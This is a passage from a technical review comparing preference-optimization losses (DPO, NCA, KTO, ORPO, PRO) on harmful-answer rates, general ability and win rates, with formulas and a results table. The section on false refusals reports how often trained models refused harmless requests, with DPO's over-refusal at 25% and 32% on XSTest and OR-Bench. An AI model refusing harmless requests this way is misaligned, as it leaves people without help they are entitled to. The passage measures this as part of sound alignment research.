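DPO's loss depends only on the gap between $a_c$ and $a_r$, whereas NCA gives each response its own terms. The two terms for the chosen response balance when $\beta a_c = \log 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, they push the chosen response toward being about a thousand times as probable as it was under the reference model, and no further. NCA always pushes the rejected response's probability down, but more weakly as that probability falls.

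In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 11.90 on average and that of the rejected response by 26.35. For a pair with these average changes and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would still apply 38% of its initial push to both responses. NCA would apply 13% of its initial push to the rejected response and 260% to the chosen one. NCA therefore pushes harder to raise a chosen response that has lost probability, while DPO's push on both responses weakens as the gap between them widens.

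This may explain why NCA preserved general ability, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. NCA beat the starting model on the mathematics problems and on two reasoning benchmarks. Robust DPO, a version of DPO that allows for mistaken preference labels, gave far fewer unsafe answers and matched the starting model on IFEval. NCA's average over the six general benchmarks was only about 0.4 percentage points higher than robust DPO's.

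NCA gave unsafe answers about three times as often as DPO on both kinds of prompt. As with Suan, a method that controls the probability of each response separately was a little less safe than DPO and slightly better on general tasks. Both experiments are consistent with weaker suppression making models slightly less safe, but both methods also change how training supports the chosen response.

### A ranking that changed with the model

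Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from the student workshop of a computational linguistics conference (EACL), compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They trained on ordinary instructions and on 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with one safe and one unsafe answer. The models then answered harmful prompts from two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The percentages are harmful output rates:

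| Method | LLaMA-7B, BeaverTails | LLaMA-7B, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.1% | 91.3% | 60.3% | 83.4% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | – | – |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 42.1% |

(The published table seems to have swapped two entries for the fine-tuned Qwen2 model. The 60.3% here is the value that fits the safety scores elsewhere in the paper.)

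DPO was much safer than KTO on LLaMA-7B, but on Qwen2, KTO gave less than half as many harmful answers as DPO. Janiak and colleagues write that the trade-offs they observed were consistent across both models, although the safety ranking reversed. They used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and 0.5 for KTO, so even the LLaMA results don't compare the two losses under equal conditions.

ORPO did worst among the preference-tuning methods on both models, and it barely improved Falcon's score on ordinary dangerous prompts. Its loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response and adds a term that compares the odds of the two responses, so it raises the chosen response's probability more strongly than it lowers the rejected one's. This result is some of the better evidence that too little suppression leaves a model harmful. But ORPO also has no reference model, and its learning rate here was eight times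 DPO's, so either difference could have contributed to its poor results.

The trained models all rarely refused harmless requests. LLaMA-7B trained with DPO refused at most 2.2% of them, far below DPO's over-refusal rates of 25% and 32% in the comparison with Suan. The difference probably comes largely from the prompts. Janiak and colleagues counted false refusals on ordinary instructions, such as a request to estimate how long it takes to paint a room. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model is much more likely to refuse.

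Results can also depend on which model judges the answers. Human annotators agreed with the main judge, Llama-3.1-70B, on 98.4% of harmful answers and on every false refusal they checked. GPT-4o agreed with it on nearly all false refusals, but GPT-4o-mini agreed only about half the time, so a study using GPT-4o-mini as the judge could have reported very different false refusal rates for the same answers.

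When Janiak and colleagues let the PPO model's KL divergence from the reference model exceed 6, false refusals rose steeply, so they chose the strength of the KL penalty partly to prevent over-refusal. They report no comparable tuning for the other methods, which is another reason not to attribute the differences between methods to the losses alone.

### Proximalized preference optimization and win rates

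In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) used Anthropic's HH data to test another way of limiting suppression. Their method, PRO, groups every response missing from the data into one "hyper response". For preference pairs, it keeps DPO's comparison and adds imaginary comparisons in which each recorded response ties with the hyper response.

Let $a$ be the log-probability that a recorded response has gained over the reference model, and $a_H$ the change in the log of the group's total probability. The loss for a tie is

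$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta(a-a_H)\big) - \tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_H-a)\big),$$

which is lowest when $a = a_H$. Since any one long response is extremely improbable, the group has a total probability close to 1 both before and after training, so $a_H$ is close to zero. The ties therefore pull rejected responses back up when they fall far below their reference probability, and do the same for chosen ones. With $\beta = 1$ and $a_H = 0$, the formula equals $\log\cosh(a/2)$ plus a constant, which is the term Suan uses for the same purpose.

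Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on HH and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with the dataset's chosen responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's answers became much longer during training and won less often. PRO's answers changed little in length, and its win rate held steady. KTO's answers roughly doubled in length, and its win rate fell by 6.64 points. NCA and KTO both beat DPO when the researchers tried a range of $\beta$ values.

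They also trained models on single HH responses labelled desired or undesired. With the full dataset, PRO won 53.4% of comparisons. Discarding 99% of the undesired responses lowered this to 48.9%, or 50.6% after retuning, so most of the undesired responses added only a few percentage points to the win rate.

Discarding 99% of the desired responses instead left about a hundred undesired responses for every desired one. PRO's win rate fell to 5.6% and KTO's to 22.6%, and both models produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Strengthening the pull toward the reference model to seven times its original setting raised PRO's win rate to 57.2%. Models can apparently learn a lot from rejected responses if something limits how far training suppresses them.

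These win rates don't show how many answers were harmful. The judge considered helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so a model could win by being briefer or more useful on the many HH prompts unrelated to safety.

A judge that considered only harmlessness wouldn't solve the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many chosen responses in the harmless part of HH are harmful. If the chosen response gives full instructions for a theft, a model that gives slightly vaguer ones wins on harmlessness, even though it has still explained how to commit the theft. A model that only says "No" may lose to a careful refusal with useful advice without having said anything harmful.
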